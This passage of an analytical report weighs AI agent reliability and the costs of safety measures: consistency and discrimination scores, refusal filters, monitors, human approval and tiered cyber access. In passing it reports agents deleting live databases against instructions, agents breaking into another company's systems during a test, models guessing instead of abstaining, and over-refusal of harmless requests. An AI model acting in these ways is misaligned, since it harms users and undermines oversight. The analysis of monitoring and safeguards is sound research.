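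The tasks came from two existing tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. τ-bench, the simulated customer-service desk mentioned earlier, has 50 airline tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 because another team had found mistakes in the other 24.

Running each task five times matters because a single run cannot distinguish between two kinds of agent. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both are 80% accurate. Over five runs, the first succeeds at least once on 99.97% of tasks, so it looks almost perfect if only its best attempt counts, but it succeeds every time on just 33%. The second scores 80% on both measures.

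The outcome-consistency score introduced earlier, (2p − 1)² for a share p of successful runs, distinguishes the two agents. The first typically scores 0.36 on a task, while the second scores 1 on every task. An airline could plan around the tasks the second agent always fails, but the first agent could fail on any claim.

### What two years of new models changed

All the newest models in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones. On the GAIA benchmark, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. One agent in the tracker's *Benchmark* table for GAIA answered only 25.7% of the questions correctly but scored 0.82 for reliability, while GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly and scored 0.79.

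The kind of task made a large difference. GPT-5.5 scores 0.61 for consistency on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency is easier at a service desk, the setting τ-bench simulates, because an agent has only a few valid sequences of actions to choose from. On the open web, which GAIA tasks often require, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search, and the error then grows. If they are right, a firm can keep a capable model and make it more dependable by narrowing its job.

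The researchers' explanation for the steadiness of many smaller models is that a larger model has more ways of solving a task, so its runs vary more. But steadiness alone is of little use to a buyer. On τ-bench, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that small 2024 model 0.76 for outcome consistency, close to the 0.80 on the university's *GPT-5.2* page. Yet Haiku completed only about 21% of the tasks, against 60% for GPT-5.2, and avoided breaking a rule in only 36% of them, against 95%.

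Newer models break rules less often, which is the best evidence that they are also safer to use. But the breaches that remain are not much milder. On a scale where a low-severity breach counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, Haiku's breaches averaged 0.70 and GPT-5.2's about 0.63, though the second figure is based on only a handful of breaches. Less frequent breaches still help a buyer who fears a single ruinous error, but they do not limit how large the loss from one could be.

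Calibration improved too, most of all in Anthropic's models. (OpenAI and Google gave the researchers computing credits, but Anthropic did not.) Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse. The researchers compare every success with every failure and measure how often the agent was more confident about the success, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent on the tracker, which got 80% of tasks right, scored 0.54.

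That is a serious weakness in a product built on handing cases back. System B in the refund-desk example avoided nine tenths of its silent errors by handing back 30% of its tasks. To choose tasks that well, it would need a discrimination score of about 0.82, but the best average across the two tests was 0.75. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models would do no better by handing back their least confident cases than by handing back cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to choose. A vendor could still build System B with fixed rules, such as a limit on refund size, but the model's stated confidence would be a poor basis for it.

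The study's limits affect some of these findings more than others. It used 26 tasks on τ-bench, so each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy, and small differences between agents there mean little. Each test used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps, and a different scaffold could change the results. Unlike the consistency figures, the compliance figures depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, a language model that read the records of each run to decide whether the agent had broken a rule.

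The test of tool failures also looks mild. The software introduced a fault into 20% of calls, but the code printed in the paper's appendix then automatically retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten remains after all three retries, so an agent would face a lasting failure in roughly 2% of calls. Most models scored near the maximum on this part of the test, but that is little evidence of how they would cope with a serious outage. Their scores varied much more when the researchers merely reworded the request.

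The first version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were because its formula wrongly gave zero to any task on which the runs disagreed, even if four out of five succeeded. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their working directory or from websites that had copied the test, and it blocked access to both. The conclusion barely changed from that of the draft, which AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* had announced as showing "only modest reliability gains" across 14 models.

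### How much of the reliability score is accuracy

Accuracy and overall reliability are closely correlated across the 15 agents (about 0.92). This appears to contradict the study's main message. The averages below, calculated from the tracker's table, help explain the apparent contradiction.

| | Six most reliable agents | Six least reliable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 36% |
| Consistency | 0.78 | 0.73 |
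| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Predictability | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Predictability accounts for about two thirds of the gap in overall reliability, and an agent can raise that score without getting better at predicting which tasks it will fail. For example, an agent that reports 90% confidence after every task would score 0.43 for predictability if it succeeded on 30% of tasks. A newer version that succeeded on 80% and still reported 90% every time would score 0.83. Its overall score would rise by 0.13, on a tracker where the most and least reliable agents are only 0.18 apart, but its confidence reports still wouldn't help its owner decide which tasks to check.

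So the correlation is weaker than it looks as evidence that reliability rises with capability. Higher accuracy does not automatically improve discrimination in the same way, and on average the six best agents are only slightly better at discrimination than the six worst.

The study's emphasis can mislead in the other direction, though. Rabanser and colleagues try to separate reliability from accuracy, but a buyer's losses depend on the number of errors as well as their pattern. No airline would use the agent that scored 0.82 for reliability but got three quarters of its questions wrong. If a newer model fails on 1% of refunds and an older one on 10%, the newer one is more dependable in the sense that matters financially to an airline, even if its failures are just as hard to predict.

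### Would enough capability make the problem disappear?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss this objection in an appendix. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and complete confidence in each of its answers is justified, so measuring its reliability separately would add no information.

Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent's average consistency is at least (2a − 1)², where a is its average accuracy. At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, so agents with the same accuracy can range from erratic to perfectly consistent. At 95% the minimum is 0.81, and at 99% it is 0.96. Near the top of the scale, greater capability therefore raises consistency whether or not the developer tries to improve it.

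They reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep designing harder tests as models improve. The first point is stronger than the second, because a refund desk's claims don't get harder when researchers write harder tests. If the work stays the same and models keep improving, the objection will eventually be right for that desk, and its owner may do well to wait. The reply holds for buyers who give better models harder work, because accuracy on that work stays in the range where it does not determine reliability.

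Even 99% accuracy guarantees only a minimum level of consistency, which the buyer can't use to predict where the remaining failures will occur. A bank that used such an agent to make a million payments would still have to find the 10,000 that were wrong.

How long a buyer would have to wait depends on the success rate it needs. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's 50% and 80% time horizons. These are the lengths of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes 50% and 80% of the time. Suppose an agent runs the same risk in every minute of work of a mistake that makes the task fail, a version of the compounding arithmetic used earlier. Its 80% horizon is then 32% of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about 1.5% of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and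 a 99% horizon of just under nine minutes. The gaps are wider if the agent can't do some tasks at all, even short ones.

In this simple model, halving the risk per minute doubles every horizon. Better models would eventually meet the cautious buyer's standard, but it would take about six doublings for the 99% horizon to reach the present 50% horizon. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If horizons tripled every year, six doublings would take nearly four years. This is a rough guide, since progress on coding tasks may not carry over to bank payments or medical records. But it suggests that a business selling reliability could find customers for several years, even if more capable models eventually become reliable enough for cautious buyers.

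### Why models learn to guess

Poor discrimination may persist partly because the usual scoring methods don't reward models for declining to answer or act. GAIA compares an agent's answer with the correct one, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. τ-bench compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct state, so an agent that passes a valid request to a clerk fails the task.

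An agent that guesses on 30 GAIA questions, with a 10% chance of being right on each, can expect three right answers and 27 wrong ones. If it abstains instead, its accuracy over the 165 questions is almost two percentage points lower, and it gets no credit for avoiding the 27 errors. A developer competing for a place on the leaderboard should therefore prefer an agent that guesses. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, guessing would lose 24 points overall, and the same developer would prefer abstention.

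OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that training creates the same incentive. When only right answers are rewarded, a model earns more on average by guessing than by admitting doubt. The paper's comparison of o4-mini with the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini, described earlier, suggests that a developer can reduce guessing while losing few right answers. Greater capability could hardly explain the newer model's caution, because it gave no more right answers than the older one.

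Rabanser and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the uneven progress in their own results. They think calibration and safety improved because developers trained for them, while consistency and discrimination were either harder to improve or not yet a target. They cannot confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private. If they are right, reliability depends partly on what developers choose to work on, and customers who pay for it could influence that choice. But if discrimination is hard to improve, rewarding abstention would produce models that decline more often without getting much better at choosing when.

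### When the strongest model handled invoices worst

A small commercial test seems to go further than the Princeton study, because the most capable setup ranked last. *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, a World Economic Forum article by Teo, describes the research, which was for a master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Teo and a co-author worked with a company that processes more than $75 billion of supplier invoices a year. They built a system of agents that investigates faulty invoices, resolves the errors it can and passes the remaining cases to a person.

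Four combinations of models processed the same 44 invoices. The premium combination, with the strongest reasoning model and a premium model for reading documents, resolved 91% without human help. A budget combination resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all 44. Every failure came in spotting duplicate invoices, which required the agent to weigh five competing rules at once. Teo thinks the strongest model reasoned too much and gave hedged answers on borderline matches that a simpler model just flagged.

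The premium setup missed four invoices, the budget one missed two and the mid-priced one missed none. If the premium and mid-priced setups were equally good, and chance decided which of them missed each of the four invoices, the premium one would miss all four about one time in sixteen. The four failures came from a single type of task, so they may share a cause that a clearer instruction would fix. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and doesn't offer the results as a final ranking.

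Teo's measure also counts resolution without human help as success, so a cautious referral to a clerk counts as a failure. If the premium model hedged and the system then sent the four invoices to a clerk, the company lost a few minutes of the clerk's time, and the premium setup behaved more like the cautious System B than like a less reliable product. If the system approved four duplicates, the company may have paid the same bills twice. A buyer would need to know the outcome of each failure, which the article doesn't give.

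The other results are more useful to a company choosing a product. When the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but gave it a cheaper document reader, the system used about 68% more computation per invoice because the agent had to clean up messy text first. Adding a supervisor that checked each output and could send work back made the system slower without resolving any more invoices. Teo notes that the test invoices contained clearly defined errors, and that a second attempt might matter more on ambiguous cases. Reliability in this test depended largely on how well the parts suited the job, which a buyer could not have judged from a model's price or its rank on a general leaderboard. The test is therefore stronger evidence against buying on reputation than it is for weaker models being more reliable.

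### Evidence that would settle the question

The findings may not hold for newer models. The most recent model in the Princeton study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026, and Princeton University notes that the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The first thing to look for is a repeat of the study with the same tasks and the latest models. If reliability rises with capability, discrimination should improve on GAIA as well as on τ-bench, and repeated runs should agree more often even on open-ended work.

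Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports on 18 models that each attempted a set of routine business tasks five times. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, solved 52% of the tasks on all five attempts, and only about 60% even on the most generous scoring. Toloka has an interest in finding faults because it sells data and testing services to AI developers.

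The small gap between those two figures suggests that GPT-5.5 failed repeatedly on many of the same tasks. If failures were random, an agent that solved 52% of tasks in all five runs would have to succeed about 88% of the time on each run, and it would solve nearly every task at least once. Repeated failures on the same tasks are more manageable than random ones, provided that the buyer can identify those tasks in advance.

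Tests for high-stakes work would have to be much larger. If an agent completed all 26 τ-bench tasks five times each without a mistake, those 130 successes would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 2.3% of the time. Even that figure assumes that five attempts at one task count as five different tasks. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence, an agent would need about 3,000 successes in a row on varied cases. Academic tests rarely have that many tasks, but a bank or an airline has far more past cases in its own records and knows how most of them turned out.

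To learn whether developers can sell reliability separately, researchers would have to look beyond size and compare models with the same accuracy, one of which the developer had trained to be consistent and to recognise its own likely failures. Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that control for model size, training data and scaffolding. If the specially trained model made no fewer silent errors while handing back tasks at the same rate, buyers would have no reason to pay extra for it.

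The scores also need to predict what happens in use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given warning of several well-known failures, including one in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. But they matched the measures to the failures after they had happened. A fairer test would score a group of agents before firms start using them, then count the errors and losses over the following year.

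## What safety measures cost in performance and money

If developers have to work on reliability directly, buyers will want to know what the product loses as a result. That depends on the measure. Some safety training makes a model more useful to almost everyone. Some filters go unnoticed by most customers but make the model useless to a few.

### The small model that people preferred

The best-known case of a safety measure improving a product is InstructGPT, a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but it had learned only to continue text from the internet. Given a question, it might reply with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it to do what users wanted. About 40 contractors wrote examples of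 good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, and chose InstructGPT 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where every fact should come from the text supplied, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The smaller InstructGPT is also far cheaper to run because it has less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so in this case safety training improved performance and reduced running costs.

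The new training also made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a term researchers already used. They greatly reduced it by alternating the new training with further training on the original text, and this did not make the contractors like the answers any less.

This result may not apply to today's models. GPT-3 was easy to improve because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. All the leading developers now train their models to do so, and buyers choose between products that already have this benefit. InstructGPT's training also aimed mostly at giving users what they asked for, so the result is little guide to how much performance or money is lost when a model refuses a user in order to protect somebody else.

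### Training a model to refuse

Developers also train models to refuse requests that could help someone cause serious harm. This training can make models refuse harmless requests too, a problem called over-refusal. Researchers measure it with harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten collections and found that over-refusal had almost disappeared on the older tests, leaving little room for improvement.

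A low over-refusal score in text does not guarantee a low one for a voice product. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless spoken requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average rate for every model, which suggests that the models had been ignoring clues in the recording. A bank's telephone line would not see refusals on that scale, because the test uses requests chosen as likely to be refused.

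The trade-off also persists in subjects where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, gives biology scores for three generations of models. The table shows these scores as failure rates.

| Failure on biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer to a severely dangerous request | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
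| Unsafe answer to a dual-use request | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Astra beats GPT-5.5 in every row of the table, so over two generations OpenAI made its models both safer and more helpful. Between Sol and Astra, though, refusals of harmless requests doubled as unsafe answers fell. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, but how much it matters depends on the mix of customers. For every thousand severely dangerous requests, Astra gives 55 fewer unsafe answers than Sol. If customers ask a thousand harmless biology questions for each of those requests, Astra also refuses 11,000 more of the million harmless questions. The true number of extra refusals is probably lower, because the test includes synthetic and adversarial prompts that are harder to judge than ordinary questions.

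In cybersecurity tests with its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

A developer can avoid some refusals by never teaching the model a dangerous skill. Zvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic kept Opus 5 weaker at cyber attacks partly by leaving out the relevant training, and that it matches the larger Claude Fable 5 on many practical tasks at half the price. A customer who wants spreadsheets and code loses very little from that omission. Customers would lose more in fields where the same training teaches both useful and dangerous skills.

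### Filters and the falling price of computing

A filter is a separate classifier that reads a conversation and stops it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's filters for blocking help with weapons have the best-documented costs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may discuss, such as high-school chemistry, and what it may not, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. They had a language model write many examples of both kinds, then used these to train one classifier to read requests and another to read answers. The second scores an answer as the model writes it, so it can cut the answer off before it is finished.

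The researchers' prototype was hard to defeat but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They then lengthened the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. A later version that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74%. A version for chemical weapons alone raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and increased the computing needed by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of a set of test attacks, while the model's own training blocked 14%.

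*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how to reduce computing by checking conversations in two stages. In one design, the first classifier used about a third as much computing as the second and passed on about 10% of conversations. Together the two used 43% as much computing as running the second on everything (33% plus 10%). False alarms in the first stage are acceptable because they send a conversation to the second stage instead of causing a refusal. The final design replaces the first classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra computing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

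| Anthropic's filter | Computing (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's new filter refuses about a third less traffic than its older one, judging by its researchers' own comparison. They measured the older design again, with the results in the table, and found that it refused 0.073% of traffic, against 0.05% for the new one. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company claims an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The saving in computing looks well supported. If the new filter needs 3.5% of the older one's computing, and the older one added 23.7%, the new one adds about 0.8%,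 close to the "roughly 1%" that Anthropic states for Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same filter would be a bigger share of a small model's running costs. The last figure for weaknesses is the least certain in the table, since it rests on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. All the researchers work at Anthropic, and outsiders have no access to the traffic behind the refusal rates.

An average refusal rate of 0.05% can also hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose a service receives a million queries, a thousand of them from toxicologists, and the filter refuses 500. Hardly anyone would notice if those refusals were spread evenly, but if they all fell on the toxicologists, the filter would block half of their queries and the average would be the same. Sharma and colleagues did find a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions.

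Anthropic seems to filter its more capable models more heavily. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on Fable 5 trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a Gates Foundation institute, was among those who complained. The 5% is not comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which is a rate per query, because a session contains many queries. If a session had 20 queries and blocks fell at random, a rate of 0.25% per query would affect about 5% of sessions, which would still be five times the earlier filter's rate. Anthropic says the filters on the next version, Fable 5.1, produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but will still block some harmless uses because the model's greater cyber skills call for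 a wider safety margin.

Safety measures can remove most of a product's value for some customers. OpenAI says in a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three comparisons in biology and medicinal chemistry because they refuse most of the questions. OpenAI is a rival and ran the tests, so a drug company should repeat them before drawing conclusions. If the claim is right, a chemist who has only the standard version of Fable can make little use of its ability in those subjects.

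Safeguards can also cancel an improvement the developer has already paid for. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests without safeguards, but that the two performed about equally with them.

### Approval, permissions and proof

With human approval, an agent must stop before a risky action until somebody agrees to it. This protects the customer from mistakes such as a deleted database, and outsiders from possible harm by the agent. The main drawback is delay. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs roughly 40 minutes for a task in one test of computer use. If the approver takes 20 minutes to notice a request, the task takes about 50% longer, even if the decision takes only a few seconds. OpenAI has tried to reduce such delays by having Astra continue with the parts of the task that don't depend on the reply while it waits.

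A second model can review an AI system's actions instead of a person. OpenAI tested this on computer tasks it had chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Automatic review cut the rate of unsafe results from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. If a review cost 10 cents per task, it would pay for itself on Sol once an unsafe result cost more than about 57 cents, and on Astra only above about $17. Astra without review also had a lower rate of unsafe results than Sol with it, so on this test the newer model was a better purchase than the older one with review added. People who expect capability to win would predict this result, but some of the gain may have come from OpenAI training Astra specifically to stay within its limits.

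OpenAI also uses classifiers to check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and these can stop it if it seems to be exceeding its authority. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may then have to review the action. For customers who build Astra into their own software, the task stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that this may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running jobs that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. A bank that runs payments overnight could find an unfinished batch in the morning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitoring has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

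Restricted permissions limit the damage from a mistake instead of trying to catch it. A firm can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to live systems or the open internet, or give it credentials that work only for certain actions. If the access token that PocketOS's agent found had been unable to delete storage, the agent could have made the same mistake without destroying anything. Restricting permissions takes almost no computing power, but the firm loses whatever the agent could have done with wider access, and its engineers have to work out what access each job needs. Some customers evidently find that a nuisance. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company is "strongly encouraging" security firms to switch their agents from full access to a mode with automatic review.

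Formal checking gives the strongest assurance but takes the most preparation. An engineer writes, in mathematical terms, a rule the program must always follow, such as that a refund never exceeds the fare paid. Checking software then verifies a proof that the program follows this rule for every possible input, not just the cases someone thought to test. An AI system can write both the program and the proof, and the buyer does not have to trust the AI, because the checker rejects a faulty proof. But the proof covers only the rule as written. If the rule leaves out vouchers, a program can pass the check and still pay a passenger twice. A percentage overhead is not very informative here, because most of the expense is in writing the rules, which may take an afternoon for a fare calculation and may be impossible for a question such as whether a bereaved passenger deserves an exception.

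### Different limits for different customers

A model that refuses the same requests from everyone blocks a hospital's security team as well as the criminals the team is trying to keep out. To avoid that, developers now sell versions with different limits to different customers. The public version of OpenAI's Astra will review code for weaknesses and write patches, but it refuses to create a working demonstration of an attack, which defenders use to confirm that a weakness is real before they spend money on fixing it. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

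Daybreak has two levels, which OpenAI first offered with GPT-5.6. Blue removes the filters around the general model, while Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra training. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports OpenAI's test results on advanced requests, such as gaining higher privileges on a system. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them, the Blue version to 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%. Removing the filters barely changed the response rate because the refusals came from the model's training, and OpenAI had to train another model to remove them. Blue is enough for ordinary defensive work; according to the Astra system card, it raises the completion rate to 100% for both Sol and Astra on tasks in finding, analysing and patching weaknesses.

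The tax does fall for a vetted customer. A security firm that would have been refused gets a working tool, and the public keeps the protection. But part of the tax moves elsewhere. OpenAI has to check applicants, watch their accounts and maintain an extra model. Customers have to prove their identity, sign legal statements and, if they hold individual accounts, use hardware security keys. If joining takes $2,000 worth of staff time, that works out at 20 cents per request for a firm that sends 10,000 requests and $40 per request for an independent researcher who sends 50. Legitimate users who never pass the vetting still bear the full tax. The scheme is also slightly less safe than refusing everyone, because a thief who takes over a vetted account gets the unrestricted tool.

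Limiting which customers can use a model also has commercial drawbacks. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, the staggered release frustrated users, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. But those users could not easily have switched to another leading developer for the same functions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all put their most cyber-capable versions behind separate access levels. As long as they do, there is less reason to fear that a less careful rival will undercut a careful one in this market.

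### When a guardrail pays for itself

The refund desk from the first section illustrates what Anthropic's two published overheads mean for a buyer. Suppose a right answer is worth $10, computing each answer costs $1, and every task the filter refuses would otherwise have been answered correctly.

| Per task | First generation (23.7% more computing, 0.38% more refusals) | Second generation (about 1% and 0.05%) |
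|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7 cents | 1 cent |
| Right answers lost | 3.8 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Total cost | 27.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Break-even cost of a silent error, if the filter catches half of System A's | $11 | $0.60 |
| Break-even rate of preventing a $1 million harm | One in 3.6 million tasks | One in 67 million tasks |

The fourth row describes a hypothetical filter with the same overheads as Anthropic's classifiers that halves System A's rate of silent errors, from 5% to 2.5%. The real classifiers are built to detect weapons information and would catch none of an airline's mistakes. At the price of the first-generation classifiers, the airline would have to consider whether the filter was worth buying. At the second generation's price, it would be worth having in almost any business, since few wrong refunds cost less than 60 cents to correct.

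The last row is closer to the classifiers' purpose. A filter that costs 1.5 cents per task is worth its price to society if it prevents even one million-dollar harm in 67 million tasks. The airline gets none of that benefit unless it is the victim, so the filter does not pay for itself from the airline's point of view. But the filter costs only 0.15% of the value of a right answer, which is too little to lose many sales, whereas the first generation's 2.75% might lose some. Falling overheads therefore matter even when they do not make safety a selling point, because developers can then afford to protect people who are not their customers.

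The result depends heavily on the customer. If the filter refused half of a toxicology laboratory's tasks, the laboratory would lose $5 per task, over 300 times the average cost, and no improvement in computing would make up for that loss. The first generation's refusal rate matters much less. Using the re-measured rate of 0.073% instead of 0.38% would lower that generation's total cost only from 27.5 to 24.4 cents, because most of the cost is computing.

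### Where the tax is real

On these figures, training a model to follow instructions has little net cost or even a net benefit, and a narrow filter against weapons adds around 1% to most customers' computing costs. The costs are substantial in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where legitimate and dangerous requests look alike, and in jobs where an agent has to wait for a person. Delay before release may be the largest cost. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber test, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. If a model sells for six months before its successor replaces it, a two-week delay cuts its selling time by almost 8%, unless rivals and the successor are also delayed.

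The most useful missing figure is the refusal rate by type of customer. Developers could publish it from their own logs, with separate rates for pharmaceutical firms, hospitals and security teams, to show whether a low average hides the loss of whole markets. The next most useful figure is the cost of monitoring AI agents, since firms want to trust agents with payments and databases. A chat filter adds about 1%, but OpenAI describes the computing used to monitor Astra as "significant", which could mean 5% of the total or 50%. Someone also needs to measure how long human approval takes in real workplaces and how often people approve without looking, because a delay that prevents no errors only slows the work.

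Even complete figures on refusals and computing costs would leave out lost sales. A chemist whose question is refused may rephrase it, apply for wider access or move the firm's account to a competitor, and these cost the developer very different amounts. To measure the lost sales, a developer would have to compare renewal rates among similar customers with and without a given safeguard.

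## What companies pay for when they choose a model

Developers have not published how renewal rates vary with a model's safeguards, so the evidence on what companies value comes from surveys, revenue figures and contract terms. Surveys are the weakest of these, because a manager can honestly report worrying about errors and still buy an error-prone model.

### What buyers say about risk

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* had by far the most participants. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people accepted. When asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they wanted or valued, 26.7% mentioned unreliability, the most common concern. Respondents complained, for example, about invented citations and about checking that took so long it defeated the purpose of using AI.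 Malicious use was mentioned by 13.0%, while 11.7% thought AI was too restricted and 6.7% feared that it could escape control or threaten human survival.

These users complained about mistakes more than twice as often as about guardrails. They also worried more about errors, which hurt the user, than about misuse, which mostly hurts other people. That fits the view that customers want protection mainly for themselves. But Anthropic sells Claude, and Claude both asked the questions and sorted the answers. One person could count under several concerns, and for many people unreliability was not the main one. The respondents were also active users, many of them private individuals, so the results leave out people who had given up on Claude because of its mistakes or refusals.

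Complaints about AI can reveal little about whether customers will buy it. Nearly half of lawyers had encountered AI's unreliability themselves, but they were also the group most likely to say that AI had helped them make better decisions. A lawyer who catches a case the AI invented may be annoyed and still find the tool useful enough to justify checking its work.

The research firm Gartner surveys company buyers and sells them advice on managing AI. According to IT Brew's *AI risk is outpacing its value*, Gartner told a conference in October 2026 that 86% of chief information officers saw AI risk growing faster than AI value. Gartner's press release on the speech (Gartner, 2026) repeats the claim but omits the percentage, the sample and the question. "Risk" could mean wrong answers, leaked data or a budget overrun, so the 86% is poor evidence of demand for a more reliable model.

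Boards may instead be pushing companies to take more risk. Help Net Security's *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* (2026) reports a Gartner survey in which 64% said organisations should take more technology risk to deliver shareholder value. In a separate Gartner survey of 308 risk managers, auditors and executives, the fourth-ranked emerging risk was losing business to rivals that use AI better. A CIO who proposes a cautious system may therefore have to persuade directors who worry about adopting AI too late.

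### What the same companies do

At the October conference, Gartner's Daryl Plummer described a "trust recession" in AI, while ITPro's *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI* (2026) reported that demand was "skyrocketing". In Gartner's survey of more than 2,000 CIOs and technology executives, 71% of organisations expected to deploy AI agents within 12 months, but only 21% had the means to govern them. At least half of the organisations therefore expected to deploy agents but did not yet have the means to govern them, though some may add controls before deployment.

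Few companies have decided in advance what level of failure they will accept. IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026), which appears to cover the same survey, reports that 31% of CIOs had guidelines for stopping a pilot from going into production and only 17% had them for abandoning a low-value system already in use.

iStart's *AI isn't ready*, a report on an earlier Gartner conference, states that 84% of CIOs and IT leaders have no formal process for tracking AI accuracy. A company that doesn't know how often its system is wrong cannot work out how much a more reliable one would save.

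In May 2025, 72% of CIOs in a survey of 506 technology leaders said their organisations were breaking even or losing money on AI, according to Gartner (2025). A year later, 58% of CIOs were under more pressure to use AI to cut costs. If errors are causing the poor returns, demand for reliability could increase, but poor returns also make a more expensive product harder to approve.

Some of the money spent on reliability goes to companies that don't build models. Gartner (2025) found that organisations that buy AI governance products from third parties were 1.9 times as likely to report higher value from generative AI. That is only a correlation, and companies that do well with AI have more systems to govern and more money to spend on governing them. Gartner (2026) argues that companies are now less concerned with whether they can build with AI than with whether they can account for what it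 does and costs. If so, buyers may want more control over models without paying developers more for it.

### Which models large companies use

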